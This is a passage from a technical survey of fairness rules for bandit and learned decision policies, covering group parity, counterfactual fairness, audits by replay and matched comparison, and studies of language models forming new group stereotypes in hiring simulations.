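Another of their examples shows how much one person can lose under equal voice. One person gets 1 from the first option and 0.99 from the second. The other gets 0 and 1. Maximising the product of their expected rewards means always choosing the second option, so the first person never gets their favourite. Equal voice splits the choices evenly, which raises the first person's expected reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and halves the second person's from 1 to 0.5. Caiata and colleagues reply that such losses are not a defect, because representation has value in its own right. That is plausible for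 a town's budget, where people care about being heard, but hard to accept where the people affected care only about the outcome and the first person would probably give way if asked.

They also compared policies on 7,776 simulated problems with known rewards. The equal-voice policies earned 97 per cent of the highest possible total on average. The policies with other aims gave people between 67 and 87 per cent of their equal say. The equal-voice policies scored 0.98 out of 1 for equality of rewards, but policies that ignored equality and maximised the total scored 0.97, because the score depends on squared differences, which are small for rewards between 0 and 1.

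Equal voice and total reward conflicted more in a test based on 50 online workers' rankings of four options. Equal voice earned 90 per cent of the highest total, and the policy that maximised the total gave people only 38 per cent of their equal say. The researchers assigned evenly spaced rewards to the four ranks, so the test left out the case in which equal voice loses the most reward, where people's second choices are nearly as good as their first.

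### What share rules do about features

Gajane and colleagues distinguish research that tries to remove bias connected with protected attributes from research that enforces a fixed allocation rule, for example in computer networks. A minimum share is an allocation rule. It ignores merit and everyone's features, so prejudice in either can't distort it, but it doesn't stop the policy from using them. Suppose a regulator required the lender in the earlier example to approve at least 20 per cent of applicants. The lender could comply by approving only married people with clean records, who are 40 per cent of all applicants. To protect unmarried applicants, the minimum would have to apply to each demographic group, which would make it a quota.

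A platform can also meet a minimum share without helping the second creator much. If the policy has access to viewers' features, it can show that creator's videos mainly to people who are unlikely to watch them.

Merit-based shares depend on features whenever those features predict reward. Suppose a married and an unmarried applicant, both with clean records, compete for one loan. Their expected rewards are 0.15 and −0.05 respectively, and merit is $e^{10\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the expected reward. The married applicant then has an 88 per cent chance of getting the loan. If the lender withholds marital status from the algorithm, both applicants have an expected reward of 0.11 and an equal chance.

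Irrelevant features do less damage here than under an ordinary algorithm. If three applicants are equally good but noise in the coefficient for registration day raises one applicant's predicted reward by 0.01, that applicant's chance of getting the place rises from 33.3 to 35.6 per cent. An algorithm that always picks the highest prediction would give that applicant the place every time.

Errors in measured merit also change the shares gradually. In the earlier hiring example, prejudiced supervisors rated the pool of women 0.6 and the pool of men 0.7, when the true values were the reverse. Proportional shares based on these ratings give the women 46 per cent of the jobs instead of the 54 per cent they merit, and the firm loses about 0.008 per hire compared with correct shares. If each pool is instead guaranteed a minimum of 20 per cent, the other 60 per cent of jobs wrongly goes to the men,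 and the firm loses 0.06 per hire.

More data won't correct either error, but a guaranteed share does keep every pool in use. In the same example, the firm needed about 711 hires from the lowest-rated pool to estimate the prejudice. With a 10 per cent minimum, it would reach that number within about 7,100 hires in total.

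## Comparing treatment across groups and in counterfactual cases

A minimum share for every creator does not ensure that women as a group do as well as men. Rules that compare groups require data on group membership, so they conflict with strict unawareness. Many of them also require the policy itself to use that data.

### Equal chances for groups

*Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) defines two rules for arms that belong to groups. *Demographic parity* gives every group the same probability of being chosen. *Proportional parity* makes this probability proportional to the number of arms in the group. In the running example, suppose the first two arms form one group and the third forms another.

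| Rule | Shares of the choices | Reward per round | Permanent loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.800 | 0 |
| Proportional parity | 67%, 0%, 33% | 0.733 | 0.067 |
| Demographic parity | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.700 | 0.100 |

Parity between groups does not protect individual arms within a group, so the third arm gets up to half of the choices while the second, which is equally good, gets none.

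For lenders who consider applicants one at a time, demographic parity usually means equal approval *rates*. When the choice is among arms, proportional parity is the closer equivalent because it gives members of each group the same average chance of being chosen, here one in three.

The simplest way to achieve demographic parity is to pick a group by lottery and run an ordinary bandit algorithm within it. Schumann and colleagues point out that regret against the best arm then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. In the example, regret reaches about 100,000 over a million rounds, and nearly all of it comes from choosing the group by lottery and would remain however well the algorithm learned.

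In simulations by Schumann and colleagues, Joseph and colleagues' algorithm came closer to proportional parity as the number of arms grew, but only because its longer chains made it choose almost at random.

Parity and withholding do not imply each other. When the lender withheld marital status, it still approved 80 per cent of married applicants and 20 per cent of unmarried ones. It could also achieve parity while using marital status, by approving a random quarter of the married applicants with clean records and a random quarter of the unmarried applicants *without* clean records. Both approval rates would be 20 per cent, but every unmarried applicant with a clean record would be refused for being unmarried.

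### Ranking people within their own group

Parity determines how often each group wins, but not which of its members should. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, propose choosing the candidate who ranks highest within their own group. For a candidate with features $x$ from group $g$, the rank is

$$F_g(x\cdot\theta) = P(X_g\cdot\theta \leq x\cdot\theta)$$

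where $X_g$ is a random member of the group and $\theta$ contains the reward coefficients. Bearth and colleagues ranked each feature within groups, whereas this rule ranks the expected reward. One of the paper's examples is a university that compares researchers from disciplines with very different citation counts.

Suppose one woman and one man apply for a job in each round. The women's expected rewards are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the men's between 0.4 and 0.8. A woman with an expected reward of 0.5 outranks 75 per cent of women, and a man with 0.6 outranks 50 per cent of men, so the rule chooses the woman.

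| Policy | Women chosen | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | 12.5% | 0.608 |
| Highest rank within group | 50% | 0.567 |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 0.500 |

If the difference between women and men is real, the rule loses 0.042 per round indefinitely. If prejudice has instead lowered every woman's measured reward by 0.2, the rule picks the better candidate every time, while a policy that uses the measured rewards uncorrected loses 0.033 per round. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether equal rank means equal merit.

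This assumption is in one respect weaker than the constant bias that Gaucher and colleagues assume, because any distortion that keeps a group's members in the right order, such as halving every woman's score, leaves their ranks within the group unchanged. But the assumption fails when the groups of applicants differ in true quality. If only exceptionally qualified women apply for an engineering job, the median woman is better qualified than the median man, and ranking within groups puts women at a disadvantage by treating the two as equals.

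Grazzi and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-Greedy, has to learn both the coefficients and the distribution of rewards in each group. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the coefficients by ridge regression on the candidates chosen in the first half of the past rounds, and add a little random noise.
2. Use these coefficients to predict rewards for every candidate who appeared in the second half, including those not chosen.
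3. Estimate each current candidate's rank by comparing their predicted reward with those of past candidates from the same group.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest estimated rank, breaking ties at random, and record the reward.

The algorithm needs no deliberate exploration because its selection rule keeps providing data from every group. If rewards vary continuously and candidates from different groups are independent, every candidate's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With one candidate from each of $K$ groups, each group's candidate is therefore selected with probability $1/K$, averaged over all the data the algorithm might have seen, so the rule satisfies demographic parity.

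Grazzi and colleagues measure regret as the total difference in rank between the candidate chosen and the highest-ranked one. With high probability, this regret is at most of order $K^3 + \sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. The $K^3$ term covers the early rounds, before the estimated ranks reliably lead to candidates from every group being chosen. With five groups and a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails, the published constants make that term about 310,000, so the bound guarantees nothing for runs of fewer rounds than that.

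In practice the algorithm learned faster. One experiment used ten candidates per round, drawn from the six largest ethnic groups in US census data, with a linear estimate of income as the reward. Fair-Greedy selected about the same percentage of candidates from each group, while two reward-maximising algorithms selected smaller percentages from four of the six. Fair-Greedy's regret in rank grew more slowly than $T$, and its ordinary regret was lower than that of random choice but higher than that of the reward-maximising algorithms.

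The two assumptions behind this result can fail. A recession changes the applicants from every group at once, so the groups are no longer independent, and many candidates tie when there are only a few yes-or-no features. US employers also face a legal obstacle, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and ranking within groups closely resembles such an adjustment.

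### Equal rewards for groups of users

When people are contexts, an equal chance of getting each option does not mean they benefit equally. Huang, Labille and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits*, consider a service that recommends educational videos, and require male and female students to get the same average reward. Their algorithm, Fair-LinUCB, adds a bonus to each video's LinUCB score:

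$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\gamma w}{2}(1 + F_a)$$

Here $F_a$ is the video's average reward for the group that is currently behind, minus its average for the group that is ahead. The designer chooses $\gamma$, and $w$ is the smallest confidence radius among the videos.

In a simulation with 30 videos by male speakers and 70 by female speakers, students learned more from speakers of their own gender. Ordinary LinUCB gave female students an average reward of 0.839 and male students 0.802. With $\gamma = 3$, Fair-LinUCB gave both groups 0.819. Removing gender and every user feature whose correlation with gender was above 0.3 reduced the original gap of 0.037 only to 0.035.

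Part of the equality comes from making women worse off. The bonus depends on the video, not the viewer, so when men are behind, the algorithm also favors videos that suit men when it recommends to women. With equal numbers of male and female speakers, LinUCB gave men 0.824 and women 0.812. Fair-LinUCB, still with $\gamma = 3$, gave both groups 0.709. Huang and colleagues note that another setting might do better, but a service would need to find it for each collection of videos.

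The protection also weakens over time, because the bonus shrinks with the confidence radius. The paper proves that regret against the best video for each student, chosen without any fairness rule, grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm with that guarantee must eventually give almost every student a video close to the best one for them, so any gap between the groups that exists when each student gets their best video will return.

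### F-UCB: the same person with a different attribute

Equal averages can hide large differences between individuals. In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021) instead ask how much a particular user's expected reward would change if only their protected attribute were different. This requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

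The graph also makes learning faster, because the learner can use it to find a *separating set*, variables that, once known, make all the other user and arm features uninformative about the reward. In the paper's email-advertising example, the set contains the send time, the template and how well the advertisement fits the user. The D-UCB algorithm keeps one average reward for each combination of values in this set. Its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{|W|T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $|W|$ is the number of combinations. If ten yes-or-no variables affect the reward but three of them form a separating set, there are 8 combinations instead of 1,024, and the bound is about 11 times smaller.

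F-UCB adds the fairness rule. Let $\mu_a(x, s)$ be the expected reward from arm $a$ for a user with other features $x$ and protected attribute $s$. For a threshold $\tau$, an arm is fair to that user if

$$|\mu_a(x, s) - \mu_a(x, s')| \leq \tau$$

In each round, the algorithm estimates this difference for every arm and adds a margin for uncertainty. It discards the arms whose total exceeds $\tau$ and chooses the remaining arm with the highest upper confidence bound.

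The rule constrains the reward received, not the choice made. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, and a woman and a man have otherwise identical features.

| Arm | Reward for the woman | Reward for the man | Difference | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 | Yes |
| C | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 | Yes |

Once F-UCB has learned these rewards, it gives the woman B and the man C. Changing only the user's sex changes the choice, so the flip probability is 1. A policy without access to the user's sex would have to treat both the same way. If women and men were equally common, it would give everyone A, and the woman would get 0.30 more reward than the man, a gap that F-UCB forbids.

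The rule does limit the difference between what the two people receive. Both have the same allowed arms, so the woman could have had the man's arm, which is worth at most $\tau$ less to her than to him. Her best allowed arm is at least as good for her, so she receives at most $\tau$ less than he does, and the same holds for him. But the rule makes the woman give up A, which is worth 0.20 more to her than B, because a man would benefit from it less. As with lotteries near a cut-off, this is hardest to defend when nothing is scarce.

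Huang and colleagues tested the algorithms for 5,000 rounds on two simulated problems, advertising emails and video recommendations. The video simulation used census records for the users and YouTube data for the videos. F-UCB made no unfair decisions, meaning decisions that break the rule at the given threshold.

| $\tau$ | Email: regret of F-UCB | Email: unfair decisions by UCB | Email: unfair decisions by D-UCB | Video: regret of F-UCB | Video: unfair decisions by Fair-LinUCB |
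|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 392 | 3,030 | 3,473 | 361 | 2,053 |
| 0.3 | 355 | 482 | 739 | 323 | 602 |
| 0.5 | 314 | 18 | 47 | 296 | 6 |

Using the causal graph only for efficiency did not make decisions fairer. D-UCB had lower regret than UCB but made more unfair decisions. In the video test, Fair-LinUCB had a regret of about 250, lower than F-UCB's at every threshold. It also made unfair decisions, which is unsurprising because it is designed to equalise the average rewards of groups, not the rewards of matched individuals.

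F-UCB's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|W|T}}{\tau - \Delta_0}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta_0$ is the largest difference that a policy already known to be fair would ever produce. The paper defines regret against the best policy without the fairness rule, but in general the bound can hold only against the best *fair* policy. In the example, giving up A loses 0.20 whenever such a woman arrives, and that loss grows in proportion to $T$.

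### What F-UCB must know in advance

The bound assumes a policy already known to be fair to every user. Even an equal lottery may not qualify. In the three-arm example, it would give the woman 0.117 more than the man on average, which exceeds the threshold of 0.1. Always choosing C would be fair, but the designer would have to know that before seeing any results. If women benefited 0.2 less than men from every arm, no policy would qualify.

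Such a policy matters most at the start, when there is not yet enough data for F-UCB to establish that any arm is fair. With $\tau = 0.1$ and after 5,000 rounds, the published margin would require more than 13,000 observations for a typical combination of values, more than the whole run could supply. Smaller margins are enough when the noise is known to be low, as it was in these tests.

The algorithm also needs a correct causal graph. The difficulty is greatest when the protected attribute affects other features of the user. If sex affects income, a woman might have had a different income if she were a man, and that income generally can't be determined from the data. Huang and colleagues then calculate the lowest and highest rewards over all possible values of that income. If those rewards range from 0.3 to 0.7, the arm can't pass a threshold of 0.1, no matter how much data the algorithm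 has.

*Identifying Best Fair Intervention* (Gao and Feng, 2021) presents a method that needs only part of the causal graph. In its example, an online marketplace chooses among several algorithms that predict clicks, and wants the one with the highest revenue among those whose revenue would change little if customers' sex were different. The marketplace must know how sex affects the variables directly connected to it, and how each algorithm produces its predictions. Other variables can remain unobserved. The method reweights results from women to estimate what the same algorithm would earn if they were men, and vice versa, then discards unfair or unprofitable algorithms in stages. The chance of picking the wrong algorithm falls exponentially as the testing budget grows, and one possible result is that none is fair. However, the guarantee covers only the final selection, so customers may receive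 unfair treatment during the test.

### Counterfactual fairness of the choice itself

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the counterfactual test to choices instead of rewards. It requires that a person would have had the same probability of getting each option if their protected attribute had been different. Unlike withholding the attribute, this accounts for its effect on other features. In the paper's example, a programme allocates counsellors' time to patients at risk of opioid misuse. Hispanic patients may report less pain for cultural reasons, so a policy that uses reported pain but not ethnicity could give them too little counselling.

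The correction calculates what each patient would have reported as a member of every group:

$$\tilde{x}(s') = x - E[X \mid s] + E[X \mid s']$$

Suppose one ethnic group reports an average pain score of 6 and another reports an average of 4. A patient from the second group who reports 5 is one point above that group's average, so they would have reported 7 in the first group. A patient from the first group who reports 7 would have reported 5 in the second. Both patients therefore have the same pair of adjusted scores, 7 and 5, and the same chance of counselling. A policy that only withheld ethnicity would treat a reported score of 5 the same way for everyone. In simulations, policies that ignored the protected attribute remained very unfair by this standard. Correcting for it made choices fairer as the sample grew, but earned less reward than a policy with full information.

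The policy has to use the patient's ethnicity in order to cancel its effect, and the correction assumes that ethnicity shifts everyone's score by the same amount. The correction also removes the whole difference between the groups, so if the first group really is in more pain, it sends counsellors to the wrong patients.

When an algorithm makes repeated decisions about the same person, its earlier choices may have changed that person's situation. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds those choices fixed when it considers the same person with a different protected attribute. Its test therefore checks whether the next decision is fair given the person's history of treatment, even if that history was itself unfair.

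### Limiting reward gaps with old data

An organisation that cannot experiment may have to choose a policy from past records. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that doing so can widen the gap between groups even when every group gains. In one test, an algorithm predicted students' exam grades and earned a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Random guesses were right for 23.9 per cent of students in one parental-education group and 21.8 per cent in the other. Maximising reward raised these figures to 69.4 and 55.6 per cent, so the gap grew from 2.1 to 13.8 percentage points.

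Their method, GC-PG, sets a limit on the gap between the two groups and adjusts the policy in small steps. While the gap is above the limit, it gives more weight to rewards for the worse-off group and less to rewards for the better-off group. If the better-off group's weight became negative, the policy would be rewarded for harming that group, so the designer may need to cap the adjustment.

RobinHood, a 2019 method, requires stronger evidence. It calculates an upper limit that the true gap is very probably below, and optimizes for reward only when that limit is acceptable. The table compares average results from logs of random choices.

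| Prediction task and groups | Limit on gap | No limit: reward / gap | RobinHood: reward / gap | GC-PG: reward / gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, by education | 0.03 | 0.526 / 0.086 | 0.137 / 0.024 | 0.521 / 0.033 |
| Drug use, by gender | 0.03 | 0.470 / 0.081 | 0.123 / 0.018 | 0.489 / 0.046 |
| Exam grades, by parental education | 0.07 | 0.611 / 0.138 | 0.507 / 0.042 | 0.612 / 0.049 |

RobinHood kept the gaps within the limits, but on drug use it earned less reward than random guessing among the four options, which would earn about 0.25. The drug dataset has fewer than 2,000 people, which is often too few to show that a policy's gap is below 0.03, even when the policy has no true gap. GC-PG earned much more reward but exceeded the limit in both drug tests.

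GC-PG sometimes earned more than the unconstrained policy. A fairness constraint cannot raise the highest possible reward, so either the unconstrained algorithm did not find its best policy or the difference was due to chance. Small losses of reward in such tests are therefore weak evidence that the constraint's permanent effect on reward is small.

Guo and colleagues also used 320,120 records of reminders to collect prescriptions, where the policy chooses when to send the message. Women collected 73 per cent of their prescriptions and men 69 per cent. The estimated rates for women and men were 80 and 73 per cent under the unrestricted policy, and 79 and 75 per cent under GC-PG. The limit therefore kept the gap at its original four points.

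### Fair choices and fair outcomes together

Withholding an attribute makes choices equal for people with the same other features, but they may still benefit unequally. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, ask when a policy can equalise both. Suppose there are two options, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the differences between women's and men's expected outcomes under each, for people with the same other features. A policy that gives both sexes the first option with probability $p$ equalises outcomes only if

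$$p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0 = 0$$

If a training course benefits women 0.2 more than men, and job-search help benefits them 0.1 less, then offering the course with probability one third and job-search help otherwise gives both groups the same expected benefit. If women did worse under both options, no probability would equalize the groups. When such a probability exists, it is almost always the only one, so the designer cannot adjust it to increase reward without making the groups unequal.

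Exact fairness of both kinds is therefore rare. Bian and colleagues look for policies where neither kind of unfairness can be reduced without increasing the other, and choose the one with the highest reward, allowing for some estimation error. They measure each kind by the average squared difference between women and men whose other features are the same. When decisions are not randomized, this is the share of people whose decision would change if their gender were different.

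The first application used 18,276 Belgian motor-insurance records. The policy classified drivers as high or low risk, the reward was the insurer's revenue, and the outcome was the customer's benefit. The second selected students for an entrepreneurship programme, with at most 179 places for 335 applicants. The reward was the probability that a student would later work at a start-up.

| Policy | Insurance: reward / unfair choices / unfair outcomes | Training: reward / unfair choices / unfair outcomes |
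|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | −9.38 / 0.33 / 1.14 | 0.23 / 0.68 / 0.12 |
| Fair choices only | −10.22 / 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.00 / 0.02 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 / 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.32 / 0.02 |
| Both | −10.16 / 0.03 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.09 / 0.06 |

In the insurance data, equal choices left outcomes substantially unequal. The combined method reduced both kinds of unfairness, but its reward was about 8 per cent lower than the highest. The researchers had to simulate the premiums and included an adjustment for gender, so the size of the gap partly reflects their assumptions.

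The training result is harder to accept as a compromise. The combined policy earned almost as much as the unrestricted one, but it was less fair on both measures than the policy designed only for fair choices. By its own principle, the method should have rejected the combined policy in favor of the fairer one. But with only 335 students, the formula used for the insurance data would set the tolerance for estimation error at about 0.26, which is larger than either difference in unfairness. The method could therefore treat the two policies as equally fair and pick the one with the higher reward.

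## Checking whether an excluded feature still affects decisions

A lender may delete the column for marital status and still leave the word "husband" in a free-text note that its software reads. A learning algorithm can also come to rely on a feature that had no influence at launch. An audit of the running system can catch both problems. It has four steps:

1. Change only the excluded feature, replay the decision with the same random draws, and see whether the choice changes.
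2. Compare how often the algorithm chooses people from different groups who are alike in the allowed features.
3. Repeat both tests as the algorithm learns.
4. Report the uncertainty in every result.

### Replaying a decision with the feature changed

To replay a decision, the auditor needs a saved copy of the algorithm as it was when it made the decision, and the random numbers it used. The auditor enters the same application twice, once as married and once as unmarried. The share of decisions that change estimates the flip probability. Nobody has to know the applicant's real marital status, because the test tries both values.

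The random draws matter whenever the policy involves a lottery. Suppose a policy approves an applicant with probability 0.7 and ignores marital status. If the auditor makes a fresh draw for each version, the two decisions differ with probability

$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

Suppose a lender approves every applicant with probability 0.7, regardless of marital status. If a test compares married and unmarried versions of the same applicant using a separate random draw for each, the decisions differ 42 per cent of the time, so this fair policy would seem to base 42 per cent of its decisions on marital status. With the same draw for both versions, the decisions never differ. Now suppose another policy lowers the probability to 0.6 for unmarried applicants. Separate draws produce different decisions 46 per cent of the time, barely more than under the fair policy. If the lender approves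 whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the applicant's approval probability, using the same number for both versions makes the decisions differ exactly 10 per cent of the time.

Replays can also reveal an influence that leaves everyone's chances unchanged. Suppose Thompson sampling is choosing between two equally good training courses, and its estimate of the coefficient for registration day is centred on zero. Some draws send Monday registrants to the first course and Tuesday registrants to the second, and other draws do the opposite. Each person has an equal chance of getting either course regardless of when they register, but changing the day in a replay always changes the choice. The auditor should therefore report the change in a person's chances as well as the flip probability.

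An auditor may be unable to fix the random draws, for example when another company runs the language model. The auditor can then estimate the chances by running each version many times. With 500 runs of each, the margin of error on a difference between 0.7 and 0.6 is about six percentage points. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test of this kind to see whether the gender implied by a name changes language models' assessments of otherwise identical résumés.

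The main weakness of replays is that they miss proxies. Changing the marital status on a form does not change the repayment record, so the lender that withheld marital status has a flip probability of zero despite the proxy effect.

### Comparing similar people from different groups

An outside auditor can compare groups using only the records of real decisions, if the law allows access to data on group membership. If a lender's policy uses only the repayment record, married and unmarried applicants with clean records should have the same approval rate, apart from chance. A gap suggests that the policy also uses something related to marital status, such as the free-text notes.

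The people compared must also have applied at about the same time. Suppose a lender tosses a coin to decide each application from someone with a clean record in its first month, and approves all such applications after that. If 20 per cent of the married applicants with clean records and 60 per cent of the unmarried ones applied in the first month, their approval rates are 90 and 70 per cent. The gap comes entirely from timing, since the lender treated both groups alike in every month.

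Averages can hide differences between groups. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) found little average discrimination against minority groups, but signals of productivity carried different weights for different groups. If a degree helped men more than women and experience helped women more than men, both could be selected at the same average rate even though women with degrees were selected less often than similar men. Comparing men and women with the same combination of education and experience would reveal this.

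This test misses proxies for much the same reason as a replay does. Matching people on their repayment records removes the effect of those records from the comparison. The auditor should therefore also publish the unmatched approval rates and examine the allowed features behind any gap between them. In the earlier lending example, those rates were 80 per cent for married applicants and 20 per cent for unmarried ones.

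### Repeating the tests and reporting uncertainty

A learning algorithm can pass an audit and fail the same audit a month later. One way to monitor it is to save a copy after each update and run the same set of test applications through every copy, so that any change in the results comes from the algorithm. Swiers and colleagues do something similar when they measure fairness regret by estimating the flip probability at every batch. For language models that remember earlier conversations, *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) includes baseline scores for different groups before any long-term interaction.

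An audit that finds no effect can still have missed one, and the auditor can calculate how large it might be. If none of 1,000 randomly selected decisions changes in a replay, the probability of a change could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Group comparisons are usually much less precise. Suppose the lender approves 90 per cent of 400 married applicants with clean records and 84 per cent of 100 unmarried ones. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 14 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either equal treatment or a serious disparity. An auditor who makes 20 such comparisons should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5 per cent level.

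Early luck can affect every later decision, so a million decisions from one run may show precisely which group that run favoured, but not whether a second run would favour the same one. Restarting the algorithm several times on simulated applicants shows how much the results vary between runs.

### How meaningless labels come to matter

A bandit algorithm can learn to base decisions on a group label even when the groups are identical and it starts with no preference among them. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths demonstrated this with Thompson sampling in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*. In each of 40 rounds, the algorithm chooses a person from one of four groups to ask for help, and people in every group help with probability 0.9.

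The algorithm's initial estimate for each group is 0.5. One success raises a group's estimate to 0.67 and a second raises it to 0.75, so the algorithm becomes more likely to choose that group again. It rarely chooses the others, so their estimates stay too low. In 50 simulations, it typically concentrated on one group and gave it a higher estimate than the rest. Its regret is zero because the groups are equally good.

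Bai and colleagues then ran two online experiments with 2,404 people in total. Participants visited a fictional city with four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and earned a cent each time a partner helped them. In the first experiment, people who chose their own partners picked their favourite group in an average of 22 of the 40 rounds and their least favourite in about five. Afterwards, participants estimated how many times in 100 attempts each group would help, and the correct answer was 90 for every group.

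| Experiment | How participants met partners | Average estimates, best group to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (399 people) | Chose for themselves | 86, 67, 57, 42 |
| 1 | Met them at random | 93, 88, 83, 76 |
| 2 (2,005 people) | Chose for themselves | 84, 72, 62, 52 |
| 2 | Met them at random | 90, 84, 77, 68 |
| 2 | Saw another person's choices and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 |

Ranking each person's groups from best to worst produces some spread even without bias, so the right baseline is people who met partners at random. Compared with that baseline, the effect was clear in both experiments, but smaller in the larger one. The last row shows that people can form the false belief without making the choices themselves. A manager who studies a bandit's records could similarly conclude that the groups it rarely chose are worse.

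The mistake is most likely when every option succeeds often. When Bai and colleagues gave the groups success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, both the algorithm and the participants found the best group and judged most groups more accurately.

### Language models that allocate jobs

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring version of this game. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each invented group applies for a vacant job. The model picks one and learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job. The 20 jobs, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor, fall into four types that differ in how much warmth and competence people associate with them.

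The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini Flash 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, DeepSeek-R1, two sizes of Qwen 2.5, three sizes of Llama 3.2, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Each played 30 games for each type of prompt.

Wu and colleagues' main measure, the stratification index, shows how far each group ends up in particular types of job. If $p_{g,j}$ is the share of group $g$'s hires that are in job type $j$, then

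$$\text{SI} = 2 - \text{average over groups of}\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_{g,j}\log_2 p_{g,j}\right)$$

The index is 0 when each group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, 1 when they are split evenly between two types, and 2 when they are all of one type.

| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair lottery | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answered | 0.89 |
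| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The lottery scores above zero because each group gets only about ten hires, too few to spread perfectly evenly. An audit should likewise compare its results with those of a fair lottery of the same size. Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that o3 also separated the groups most in the version of the study published in July 2026.

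Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of bias in answers to single questions, tended to do worse here. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw firmer conclusions from early results and so explore less. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so these figures may not describe current models.

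The models mostly did not start with these associations. The jobs that a given group received varied between runs about as much for the models as for people. Wu and colleagues also asked some of the models to fill single vacancies without any feedback, and combined 400 choices for each model and prompt. The resulting indices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. A lottery with 400 choices would score only about 0.02, so some models probably did start with weak associations. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had none because they compared the indices with 0.25, the lottery's score for 40 choices. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest index when answering directly, and its job assignments in that condition also varied least between runs.

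The results differed when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among applicants from real groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) for stereotyped jobs. The index was between 1.21 and 1.52, and the assignments were much more consistent from run to run. This suggests that the models were mainly reproducing existing stereotypes.

Biases specific to one model require a different audit from biases that models share. If each employer's model has its own stereotypes, pooling many employers' decisions will cancel them out, so the auditor has to examine each deployment separately. Shared biases add up across employers. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared callback rates for models from ten providers and found that systemic exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups.

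### What reduced the separation

Wu and colleagues tried three kinds of intervention, the simplest of which changed how the models ran. Asking the models to reason before answering usually lowered the index slightly, but the drop was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had no significant effect on three of four models and left the fourth above the human level.

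Changing the task had mixed results. The models still separated the groups when they assigned refugees to cities or conscripts to military camps, with average indices of 1.13 and 1.26. When applicants succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, GPT-4o's choices were close to a fair lottery, presumably because repeated failures kept it from settling on one group. With more realistic success rates, which differed between jobs, its index was 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

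In the refugee task, giving the models each person's age and education reduced the index for ethnic groups by 0.70 on average, while giving them hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by only 0.42. A lower index for ethnicity does not show that the decisions became fair, because a model may have linked the same lucky results to age instead, and age may also be a protected attribute. An audit therefore has to test every excluded feature, including those that had no influence before.

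The last kind of intervention changed the instructions. Asking the models to be fair, describing equality as one of their values, or describing diversity as a value of the city helped only sometimes. A bonus for variety worked much more reliably. For each hire, the model earned an extra

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{previous hires from that group for that type of job}}$$

After three hires from one group, a fourth adds a bonus of 0.25, while hiring from an untried group adds 1. Suppose the model estimates a success rate of 90 per cent for the familiar group and 50 per cent for the untried one. Its expected reward is then 1.15 from the familiar group and 1.5 from the untried one, so it hires from the untried group. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini scored below both the lottery and people with the same incentive.

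The bonus balances groups by making the model rely more on group labels. Changing an applicant's group can change the decision, so a policy with this bonus can pass a comparison of group rates but fail a replay. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus reduced the number of successful hires when each group really was best at a different type of job. An employer would need to know whether such differences exist before using the bonus, and the models were poor at detecting them. In another test, each group had a success rate of 90 per cent in its best type of job and 75 to 85 per cent in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, partly because the test offered only about ten vacancies of each type.

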